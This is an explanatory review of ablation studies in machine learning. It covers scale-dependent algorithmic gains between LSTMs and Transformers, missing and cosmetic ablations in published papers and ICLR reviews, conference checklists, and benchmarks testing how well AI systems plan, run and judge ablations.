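Some algebra shows why the slope matters so much. Suppose the old algorithm follows L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α) and the new one follows L − 1.9 = b × C^(−β), where L is the loss and C the compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old algorithm's compute gives

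gain(C) = (a / b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the slopes α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every budget, so one small ablation is enough to measure it. If the new algorithm has the steeper slope, the gain grows with C.

According to Epoch AI, the Transformer used about 10^15 FLOPs to reach the first of those two losses and 3 × 10^16 to reach the second. Compute rose 30-fold while the gain rose about 4.1-fold, so the exponent is 0.42. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6.

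The gain from changing how labs divide compute between model size and data also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a lab would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times the data. The "Chinchilla" rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, increases both at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain instead of training models to compare the rules. The table gives the formula's results next to those from the line through the two LSTM measurements.

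| Training compute (FLOPs) | Modern Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla rule over Kaplan rule | Modern over Retro Transformer, if exactly parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 16× | 2.6× | 1.3× |
| 10^18 | 110× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 10^20 | 770× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 10^22 | 5,300× | 3.4× | 1.3× |

A team that compared the two rules at 10^18 FLOPs would have found a gain of less than 10% and might well have dropped the idea. At 10^22 FLOPs, switching rules saves more than two thirds of the compute. The gain in the LSTM column depends even more on scale. If the same trend continued down to 10^13 FLOPs, the Transformer would be slightly worse than the LSTM.

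### Adding up to 2023

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, taken from a trend line through notable AI models rather than from the largest runs. At that scale, they attribute a 725× gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7× to the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6× to all the changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale. Most of that 2.6× is the literature estimate for mixture-of-experts. In the ICML 2026 conference version, they put the total gain at 6,930×, with close to 90% of it, on a log scale, coming from the two scale-dependent changes. Their November 2026 revision lowers the total to 3,360×.

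The two totals fall short of Ho's 22,000× by factors of 3.2 and 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the gap. Their rough estimates for data and tokenizers multiply to 4.8×, which would raise the totals to about 33,000× and 16,000×. Data and tokenizers could therefore account for most or all of the gap, but the error in each factor is large enough that a close match is only weak evidence that they do.

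The 22,000× figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, which gives 22,000× in 9.6 years and about 93,000× in eleven. The uncertainty in the rate matters even more. With updated data, the 95% interval for Ho's estimate runs from 1.5× to 64× a year, and 1.5× a year compounds to only 86× over eleven years. At that rate, the improvements measured in the small ablations and estimated from the literature would account for nearly all of the gain.

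Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline and on how fast compute grows. A series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even without new algorithms, but has a constant 2× gain over an ordinary Transformer, with no annual improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar point with figures from the paper's first version, in which the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400× if compute grows along the trend line for notable models but only 155× if it stays at 10^18 FLOPs.

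### The old network, its tuning and the long extrapolation

Most of the total now rests on one comparison, so the quality of the LSTM matters a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with one layer and left out variants developed after 2018. They cite a study by Greff and colleagues that found earlier variants didn't improve on the standard design, and they report that one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. They also improved the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by removing dropout, a technique that guards against memorizing small data sets. The LSTM was still at a disadvantage because its learning signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers trained on sequences of 128.

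*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, does at least as well as Transformers for the same training compute. Since a better recurrent network can apparently match Transformers, the huge gain came from replacing a particular older LSTM, not from giving up recurrent networks in general. The historical account still holds, because nobody had an xLSTM in 2017.

The tuning of the LSTM is harder to defend. Gundlach and colleagues ran the same search over learning rates for all three designs at four or more sizes, and used a fitted trend to set the rate at the others. They took most other settings from earlier work. They concede that some "golden" combination of settings might shrink the gap or even change the slopes. They note that the Modern Transformer's exponent, 0.094, falls within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that Porian and colleagues found. But that supports only the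 Transformer's line. The LSTM's slope is the one in doubt, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that tuning matters most for small models. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen combinations of settings. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they couldn't recover a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

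If LSTMs behave the same way, poor tuning would have hurt small ones more than large ones. The LSTM's line would then look too steep, and the true gap would grow even faster than Gundlach and colleagues report. But Lourie and colleagues studied Transformers, and a learning rate set by trend could also be furthest from the best value for the largest LSTMs, which would make the gap seem to grow faster than it does.

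Extrapolation is the most serious weakness. Epoch AI's essay, in which Ho accepts that scale dependence probably matters, objects that the LSTM runs stop below 10^17 FLOPs while the conclusions reach 10^23. The line through two points shows how fragile this is. It gives a gain of about 5,900× at the budget assumed for 2023, but if the second measurement had been 20× instead of 26×, the result would have been about 1,700×. (Gundlach and colleagues fitted many more points, and their total implies a gain below 5,900×.)

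They reply that their experiments are only slightly smaller than those in which researchers first studied many of these innovations. They also compare estimates at an intermediate scale: for 2017, their line gives a 91× gain from LSTM to Transformer, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 60× and Sanderson and colleagues 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOPs. All three are far above 6.28×, which supports the claim that the gain grows with compute. But the extrapolated figure is the highest of the three, and if the line is too steep, the overestimate will be larger by 2023.

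### Later evidence on which gains depend on scale

Some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also grow with compute. They used a constant 2× for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 FLOPs in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. In their revision, Gundlach and colleagues accept that gains from newer ways of scaling these models might depend on compute, but place those methods outside the period they studied. The larger figures would strengthen the main conclusion if they are right, but the two studies disagree too much to settle the size of the gain.

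The placement of normalization is another candidate. Lourie and colleagues trained models with normalization either before or after each sublayer, at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and found that the modern placement scales better across that range. The Retro Transformer uses the old placement, yet its scaling line ran nearly parallel to the modern model's. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Retro Transformer differs in three other ways and was tested only up to 29 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues also found that which placement is better beyond the tested sizes depends on what is assumed about minimum loss. If both designs approach the same minimum, the modern placement stays ahead, but if each has its own, the old one eventually overtakes it.

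Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve by about 1.6× a year when model size and data stay fixed. This is close to the fixed-size gains in the original study and offers some confirmation of them, though both studies have the same lead author. Most studies of published models have not tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that the gains are the same at every scale, and leaves the alternative to future work.

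These results cover only part of AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no ablations on data, because losses on different data sets aren't comparable, and they left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Several innovations with tiny gains in training efficiency, including RMSNorm, were also worth keeping because they made training more stable.

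### Ablating at several sizes

A developer can reduce the problem by measuring each change at several sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes such a procedure. Before the final run of Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, the team tested every proposed change on a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. At each size they calculated the same ratio that Gundlach and colleagues use, and they accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute across sizes without hurting stability or performance on other tests. They treated differences below 5% as noise.

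Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, a threshold more than a hundred times the size of the model in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Lourie and colleagues think much smaller models can be informative if researchers tune them thoroughly. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But they limit that advice to changes in the model, and warn that small experiments are a poor guide to changes in the data.

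Interactions between changes need a separate check. Reflection occasionally combined many proposals and trained the next larger model on the ladder with them. If the combination performed as projected, it became the new baseline. This can reveal that changes clash, but not which ones.

The ladder also has to reproduce the conditions of the final run. Beam's training went through its data 1.73 times on average, whereas a small model needs so little text that its training would never repeat a page. A strict quality filter would then appear to have no downside, because fresh text could always replace what it removed. Reflection therefore shrank the data along with the model, so that small models repeated their text about as often as Beam would.

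## What surveys of papers and reviews find about missing and selective ablations

A company like Reflection has a practical reason to find out which changes help its model, since useless components waste compute. Researchers writing a conference paper have a weaker reason, because they mainly need to convince reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 that papers too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations, when sometimes only one of the tweaks produced the gain. Readers then think that every tweak is necessary. Proposing several improvements also makes the team look as if it did extra work, when it did too little because it didn't test them.

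Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that peer review encourages this, because reviewers value technical novelty and a new architecture looks more novel than a better learning rate. They gave examples, preferring ones from well-established researchers to avoid singling out students, so their paper shows that the problem occurs in strong research groups but not how common it is.

### How tuning changed a ranking

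One of their examples is the language-model comparison mentioned earlier. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent networks, the human-designed Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and one called NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of parameters and had an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings. For one of the LSTMs this took about 1,500 trials.

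The table shows perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| | Earlier published result | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 4.3 |

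The LSTM went from last place to first. Retraining with new seeds moved the scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is probably real. The LSTM also did best on a second dataset, Wikitext-2, by a wider margin. On a third, Enwik8, it tied with the RHN. The published RHN result remained slightly better, probably because the RHN's designers had trained it for about ten times as long.

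The RHN gained least from the new tuning. Melis and colleagues think its designers had already tuned it more thoroughly than the LSTM, an imbalance they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". A team spends months adjusting settings with its new component in place, so later comparisons favor that component even if the team is honest. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their own setup favored the LSTM, but they consider uneven tuning more likely.

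Their ablations show that the LSTM's performance depended on two regularization techniques as well as on tuning. Without variational dropout, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5, and without sharing weights between the input and output layers, it rose to 63.2. Either removal would have put the LSTM behind the RHN. But the published LSTM that scored 69.0 already used both techniques, so they can't explain the 10.7-point improvement over it.

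### What ICLR reviewers ask for

The best recent figures on missing ablations come from reviews. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. They used them to build *AblationBench*, which tests whether language models can plan ablations. For 48% of the submissions, at least one review contained the letters "ablat".

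A reviewer who mentions ablations may be praising those already in the paper. Abramovich and Chechik therefore used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify requests for a specific new ablation. They found such requests in the reviews of 5,960 papers, or 26% of all submissions.

The filter was strict, so it probably missed some requests. A review that complained only of a "lack of ablation study" counted as zero requests, while one that named two parts of a memory module to test counted as two. A request for results "without the memory module" would not have counted if the reviewer never used the word ablation. On a hand-labeled sample, the filter gave the right number of requests in 88% of cases. That sample came from papers that had already passed the filter, so it can't be used to estimate how many papers the filter wrongly excluded.

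In a random sample of 50 of these papers, the authors accepted the requested ablations as valid in 41 cases and added them to their reply or to a later version. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 69% to 90%. Authors also have a strong incentive to agree with the reviewers grading their paper, so some may have run ablations they thought pointless, but the requests were evidently reasonable enough to carry out.

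The share of papers that lack an important ablation could be higher or lower than 26%, because these numbers measure what reviewers ask for. A reviewer can request another ablation from a paper that already has a dozen, and a request in any one of a submission's roughly four reviews was enough to count it among the 5,960. A paper with no ablations can also go uncounted if its reviewers care more about something else.

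ICLR accepted 31% of the 5,960 papers, the same as its overall rate. Abramovich and Chechik infer that reviewers' attention to ablations appears independent of the final decision. The matching rates could also arise if reviewers request ablations mainly from papers they find promising, and the missing ablation then lowers those papers' acceptance rate to the average. Authors who supplied the ablation may also have done better than those who didn't, a difference that a single rate for all 5,960 papers would not show.

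In another part of the project, Abramovich and Chechik started with 203 papers and kept the 83 that had both an ablation study and public code. This gives only a rough idea of how many papers lack ablations, because a paper could be excluded for lacking either one, and the 203 were an unusual group, drawn from earlier benchmarks and from winners of best-paper awards. The 83 papers do show that researchers use "ablation" for more than removing a component. Of their 230 ablations, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one.

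### What surveys of papers have counted

Surveys of published work have counted baselines, data sets and repeated runs, all of which affect how much readers can trust an ablation. They have not established how many papers include ablations or how many teams retune the ablated versions.

The nearest substitute is a questionnaire by Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), *Survey of Machine-Learning Experimental Methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, which asked authors at both conferences how they ran their experiments. The response rate was 36% at NeurIPS and 49% at ICLR. Most respondents said they had tuned their baselines as well as their own models, which is better than the Melis example might suggest. But almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and they typically tried fewer than 50 configurations, compared with the 1,500 that Melis and colleagues used for one LSTM.

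Researchers typically reported four results for each model on each task, and about half used a different seed for each experiment. If a score varies by one point from seed to seed, four runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference, so an effect smaller than about 1.4 points would be hard to tell from noise. These answers describe main models and baselines, and ablated versions may well get less care. Researchers who responded may also be more careful than those who didn't.

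Controls were much worse in the literature on pruning (removing parameters from a trained network to make it smaller). *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 papers. More than a quarter included no comparison with another pruning method, and another quarter compared with only one. Only one of the results on the four most common combinations of network and data set (excluding MNIST, a very easy data set) included any measure of random variation.

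Blalock and colleagues then pruned over 800 networks themselves. With the same method and settings, one seed gave 88% accuracy and another 61% near the point where heavy pruning starts to ruin a network. Reported differences between methods are often well below one percentage point.

Researchers usually continue training a network after pruning it, to recover lost accuracy. When Blalock and colleagues compared published results for methods that all remove the smallest weights, they found that differences in implementation, pruning schedule and this later training caused almost as much variation as switching to a different pruning rule. If a paper introduces a new rule and also uses a better schedule, a gain credited to the rule may therefore come from the schedule.

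*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys and critical analyses for such failures across the field. Unequal tuning and mismatched underlying networks came up repeatedly, including in work on image generators, graph networks and learning from partly labeled data. In metric learning, where a network learns to judge how similar two images are, several groups repeated earlier comparisons under equal conditions and found only marginal differences between the best methods. Most of the apparent progress had come from newer underlying networks and more tuning.

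These surveys are good evidence that misattribution occurs in many subfields. They can't show how often it occurs, because researchers tend to write critical surveys about fields where they already suspect a problem. Liao and colleagues also randomly sampled papers from four conferences, 103 of which were usable, but they counted only data sets (4.1 per paper on average) and metrics (2.2).

Even a careful review can be imprecise about what caused an improvement. Liao and colleagues write that PPO outperforms TRPO when both algorithms use the code-level optimizations or neither does. That is true on Hopper, but not on Walker2d without the optimizations or on Humanoid with them.

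### Errors in running the ablation

A team can also run a full set of ablations in good faith and still get misleading numbers. *ABLATOR* lists several ways this happens, with examples from its own experiments on tabular data.

One error comes from reusing tuning runs as an ablation. Automatic tuners try promising options more often, which helps find a good model but biases comparisons against the alternatives. In one experiment with five optimizers, random sampling gave each about 20% of the trials, while a tuner gave 76% to plain stochastic gradient descent. The tuner tested few settings for the other four, so they looked worse than they had under random sampling. Averaging the tuner's trials for each optimizer would therefore measure how the tuner allocated trials as well as how the optimizers performed.

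Another error is survival bias. Larger models run out of memory more often, and if the crashed runs are left out of the analysis, the remaining results come disproportionately from smaller models. If a component helps only large networks and most of the large runs crash, the ablation would show little benefit. A third error is writing separate code for each version, since small differences in implementation can change the score. *ABLATOR* recommends keeping all versions in one program and switching components on and off through settings.

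An optimizer's rank can also depend on whether the comparison uses average or best scores. In the same study, RAdam had an average rank of 3.75 on regression data sets by mean score, but 2.25 by best run. Both summaries are legitimate, and a team that hasn't chosen one in advance can pick whichever suits its argument.

### Four kinds of cosmetic ablation

A *cosmetic ablation* is one that could hardly have counted against the paper's claim. It may result from deliberate choice, habit or a lack of compute, and readers can't tell which from the ablation table.

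The simplest way to produce one is to ablate something trivial. The team with the photograph classifier could publish a table in which the filter removes 5%, 10% or 15% of the images. If every row scores about 71%, the filter looks robust, but the table can't show whether the team needs it because every row includes it. Reviewers sometimes notice that the important ablation is missing. In one example from Abramovich and Chechik, a reviewer found the improvement over a rival method insignificant and asked for an ablation of the proposal's central function.

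An untuned comparison is harder to spot. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a new optimizer whose inventors reported that it beat a widely used one. Another researcher, Jordan, found that they had tuned the older optimizer improperly. Jordan published the finding only on Twitter, saying that the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that anecdotes like this probably have two sides, since no independent expert has judged them.

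Comparing single runs can make a useless component look helpful if the team chooses which run to report. Suppose a component has no effect and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point. If the team trains the full system five times and compares its best result with one run of the ablated version, the component will appear to add about 1.2 points on average, even though both scores are real measurements.

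Finally, the team can choose a favorable order for a cumulative ablation. In the case of PPO and TRPO, the scores published by Engstrom and colleagues allow both orders:

| Points credited to the PPO algorithm | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm added first, then the optimizations | −56 | +88 |
| Optimizations added first, then the algorithm | +242 | −224 |

Someone who wanted to promote PPO could make it look helpful on both tasks by adding the optimizations first on Walker2d and the algorithm first on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues reported all four versions, so readers can see that PPO's apparent benefit depends on the order. A cumulative table shows only one order and omits the score needed to check the other.

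Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these four things happens. Someone could measure it for trivial ablations by reading a random sample of papers. The others are harder to measure because most of the evidence is in tuning logs, discarded runs and untested combinations that never reach the paper.

### What checklists ask and what they have changed

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors fill in when they submit. The 2023 AutoML conference checklist, which *ABLATOR* includes with its answers, has an item on whether the authors ran ablation studies to assess the impact of different components, and separate items on tuning, repeated runs and error bars. A team could still answer yes to the ablation item after running only a trivial ablation.

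The checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, concentrates on statistics. According to Recht's *Standard Error of What Now* (2025), the 2021 checklist had a single line on the subject, a question about whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds. Recht considers much of the later growth excessive, but calls the original question "not the worst question in the world" because it's worth knowing whether a result is stable. Under the newer guidance, as printed in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should also state which source of variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them.

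That detail matters for ablations because error bars from repeated evaluation alone don't capture seed noise, which is the pseudoreplication problem described earlier. *Focal Reward* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, acknowledges in its checklist answer that the main results average several evaluation runs, but that the team did not repeat all the training runs with different seeds because of the cost.

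The NeurIPS *paper information checklist* allows authors to answer "no" with a justification, and gives as an example that computing error bars would take too much compute. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI agents to do machine-learning research, gives the same reason for not repeating its training runs. The exception is sensible, since otherwise only rich laboratories could publish, but it applies most often to large training runs, where crediting a result to the wrong cause wastes the most compute.

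The NeurIPS reviewing rules don't mention ablations either. Under the general guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers must judge whether the claims are well supported and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. If a paper combines existing techniques, reviewers should ask whether the authors explain the reasoning behind the combination, which they can do without running an experiment. The rules come closest to requiring attribution for papers that apply existing methods to a practical problem, which should analyze why particular choices work or fail. Reviewers can treat a missing ablation as a sign of poor support, as many at ICLR do, but they don't have to.

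Checklists seem to change what authors disclose. According to Joelle Pineau's slides on the NeurIPS reproducibility program, under 50% of papers linked to code in 2018 and 75% did in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist and a code policy. It's unclear from these figures which of the two helped, and code sharing was becoming more common anyway.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied 10,405 responses to a checklist used at four language-processing conferences. The checklist's 19 items covered the number of tuning trials, the range of each hyperparameter and summary statistics such as error bars, but not ablations. Authors seem to have reported several items more often after the checklist was introduced. The evidence is imperfect because the earlier figures came from people checking papers by hand and the later ones from authors describing their own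 work.

Authors' checklist answers can overstate what their papers provide. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors said they provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. In their own data, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but papers with all "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking, and they take the lower acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judge the paper rather than the checklist.

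Reviewers have little time to check such answers, and NeurIPS doesn't press them hard to do so. Its checklist page describes the answers as one factor in the evaluation, and its 2025 instructions merely told reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the conference's 2024 test of an automated alternative, in which a language model compared 234 volunteered papers with the checklist. Such a tool can detect a missing statement about seeds but not the runs that a team left out.

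A reviewer's request is a stronger incentive than a checklist, because the author must answer a particular person about a particular component. The 41 accepted requests suggest that such requests often work. But the author runs the ablation, usually in a hurry, and would benefit from a large drop in the score, since a result showing that the component contributes nothing would weaken the paper just before the decision. Schaeffer and colleagues note that reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks and rarely face consequences for poor reviews, so few are likely to ask whether the author retuned the ablated version.

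Other researchers could run the ablation after publication, but they have little to gain either. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate conference track for refutations. NeurIPS now accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, provided the result contradicts a popular belief and changes how researchers approach an important question. The finding that clipping isn't the main source of PPO's advantage might have qualified, but an ablation showing that one of the four new parts in an ordinary paper does nothing almost certainly wouldn't.

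## Whether AI systems can plan, run and audit ablations

AI systems could take over some of the work of running and checking ablations from authors and reviewers. A reward that requires ablations would need an agent that can do the experiments and a grader that can judge them, and in practice the grader would often be an AI model too. Researchers have tested planning, running and auditing separately, and the results differ considerably.

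### Planning which components to test

AblationBench, the source of the ICLR review counts above, has two planning tasks. In the author task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. Abramovich and Chechik compare these with the ablations actually run for that paper. The task covers 83 papers with 230 ablations in total. In the reviewer task, a model reads one of 350 complete ICLR submissions and proposes two missing ablations. Each counts as correct if a reviewer asked for it.

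Recall is the share of the real ablations that the model found, and precision is the share of its proposals that match a real one. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model can't get a high score by doing well on only one.

The best system, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the real ablations, averaged over the two tasks, with a precision of 33% and an F1 score of 0.35. Letting it open files and work in several steps instead of answering a single prompt made no meaningful difference. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, found 33% of them, so newer models have improved only a little on this task.

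Ten doctoral students in machine learning also tried the author task, on one paper each. Their F1 score was about 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the best model on the same papers. The students chose their papers from a list of 15, so they may have picked topics they knew well. Most of their advantage came from precision, which was 1.82 times the model's, partly because they made fewer proposals. Models tend to make all five allowed proposals whatever the paper, but the median paper has only three ablations. If no two proposals can match the same ablation, five proposals for such a paper can't have a precision above 60%.

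A low score could also mean that the models proposed good ablations the authors hadn't thought of. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals for this and found that 58 matched a real ablation, 7 others were valuable, and 40 were neither. The benchmark therefore underrates the model slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

Models were much better at finding ablations that remove a component than at finding those that modify one. The modifications they proposed often changed a hyperparameter value rather than sensibly replacing a central part. This weakness matters for essential modules like those Newell described, which an agent has to replace rather than delete. For a plain leave-one-out table, an agent mostly needs to find components to remove, which models can already do.

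### Designing a single ablation

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can design an ablation when the component is already chosen. Each model received a summary of a language-processing paper, including its main results, and the name of one module. It had to write a design for ablating that module, with a research objective and a procedure. The benchmark has 1,500 examples from 807 papers.

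Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 on importance (would we learn something about the module?), faithfulness (does the design fit the paper's setup?) and soundness (is it consistent and clear enough to carry out?).

| | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in the original paper | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| Human expert | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
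| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.23 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.12 | 3.87 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.27 | 3.08 | 3.49 | 3.28 |

The table shows the three best of the 18 models and the worst one. The gap between the best models and the experts was widest on faithfulness. These models wrote plausible ablations that didn't fit the system being studied.

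Zhao and colleagues also examined 100 designs with an average rating below 3 and found five typical errors. Some designs contradicted the paper's baseline or got its facts wrong. Some were too vague to repeat or depended on unavailable data and tools. Some ablated only part of the module or left out a comparison group. Others focused on something insignificant, and others had gaps in their logic. A design that tests an insignificant part would produce a cosmetic ablation even if an agent ran it perfectly.

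Many of these errors are easy to fix once someone points them out. Experts wrote up to 50 words of feedback on each of 20 failed designs from GPT-4o, and the model revised them. Average faithfulness rose from 2.1 to 4.2, and average soundness from 2.0 to 4.6. Zhao and colleagues chose these designs for their low ratings, so a second attempt without feedback might also have scored somewhat better, but probably not by two points.

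All 18 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. AblationBench has newer results, but even GPT-5.4 is a generation older than GPT-6 Astra, which neither study tested. The scores are best read as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

### How well automatic judges agreed with people

Both projects also tested whether a model can do the grading, and got very different answers.

AblationBench uses three models as a judge, which vote on whether a proposed ablation and a real one test the same idea. Each model gets the ablations in a different random order, and in the author task it isn't told which list is the real one. The judge's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.62. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means that they agree on 81% of cases. The kappa was 0.66 in the author task, where the real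 ablations are listed, and 0.57 in the reviewer task, where the judge has to find them in the text of a review.

In *ABGEN*, the automatic judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated designs on the same 1-to-5 scale as the experts. It did not separate good designs from mediocre ones, even with the original paper's ablation for reference. Its overall ratings for the 18 models all fell between 4.65 and 4.96. It gave the human experts' designs 4.82 for importance, 4.84 for faithfulness and 4.33 for soundness, and GPT-4.1's designs almost the same ratings (4.82, 4.84 and 4.28), although people saw a clear difference between the two.

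Zhao and colleagues then tested 14 models as judges, measuring how well their ratings of individual designs correlated with the experts'. For overall quality, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a correlation of 0.31, while GPT-4.1-mini reached only 0.19. The experts agreed well with one another, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.78, so the standard wasn't too vague to apply consistently.

Kappas and correlations aren't directly comparable, and the two projects used different models. But AblationBench's judge probably did better mainly because its question was narrower. Deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same experiment takes much less judgment than deciding whether an experiment is worth running. Newer models can't be the main reason, because o3-mini, the older model, agreed with people about as well as GPT-5.4 did (0.58 and 0.56).

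### Reproducing a model and then ablating it

In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs ablations on other people's code. They tested it on three published biology models, CPA, GEARS and BioLORD, which predict how the activity of thousands of genes in a cell changes when an experimenter alters one or more of them. The agent first installs the software, fixes whatever is broken and reruns the original evaluation. It then changes one component at a time, each in a separate copy of the code, and trains and tests each modified version.

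To decide what to ablate next, the agent uses a *bandit* algorithm, a rule for dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. Each completed ablation earns

reward = |change in score| − 0.01 × GPU-hours

and the agent picks the kind of ablation with the highest value of

average reward so far + β × √( ln(T + 1) / n )

where T is the number of ablations run so far, n is how many of them were of this kind, and β sets how much the agent explores. The second term is large for options it has rarely tried. This reward steers the search toward components with large effects, in either direction. It isn't an attribution reward, since a correct finding that a component does nothing earns less than zero.

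| Share of tasks completed without help | Reproduction | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AblateCell | 96.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Human experts | 72.3% | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| RepoMaster | 69.4% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 15.7% | 45.8% | 9.7% |

The six human experts had two hours per task, not counting training time, and at most five attempts at debugging each experiment. They would surely have finished more with more time. RepoMaster and Mini-SWE-Agent, both general-purpose coding agents, ran on GPT-4o. They lacked the library of notes on this type of model that Xia and colleagues had prepared for their own agent, AblateCell. Without that library, AblateCell's success rate fell to 70.2%, still far above the rates of the other two agents.

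Xia and colleagues also asked whether AblateCell finds the components that matter. For each of three biology models, three experts agreed on the five most critical components. AblateCell's top five matched theirs 93.3% of the time, equivalent to 14 of 15. The paper compares this with 13.3% for random selection, but that baseline is too weak. The models have 12, 15 and 9 candidate components, so picking five at random from each would match 44% of the experts' choices on average. The paper's random method scored lower, presumably because only 36% of the ablations it proposed ran successfully.

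AblateCell's result is impressive even against 44%, but the test was fairly easy. The agent could run up to 25 ablations, in five rounds of five, while a complete leave-one-out table would have taken only 9 to 15. Choosing ablations well should matter more in systems with too many components to test them all. The experts drew up their lists after seeing ablation results, so the lists weren't an independent standard. The experts also didn't fully agree with each other, since any two shared about 83% of their top five.

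The choice of score also complicates the ranking. Xia and colleagues call a component critical if ablating it changes the main score, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity, by at least 5%. They identify a network that passes information between related genetic changes as the most critical component of GEARS. Disabling it raised the squared error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation by only 0.012 from 0.9875, or 1.2%. That is below their own threshold for a critical component. An agent rewarded for naming critical components would need to know which score counts.

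All the ablated versions also kept the learning rate from the original code, so the measured effects are likely to be too large.

### Choosing a controlled comparison unprompted

AblateCell's software has the controlled comparison built in, so the agent doesn't have to think of it. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models think of it by themselves. Its tasks use simulated systems and aren't about machine learning. Each system has variables with meaningless names, and the agent has a budget for observations and experiments to find out which ones directly affect an outcome. To isolate a direct effect, the agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed, as in an ablation.

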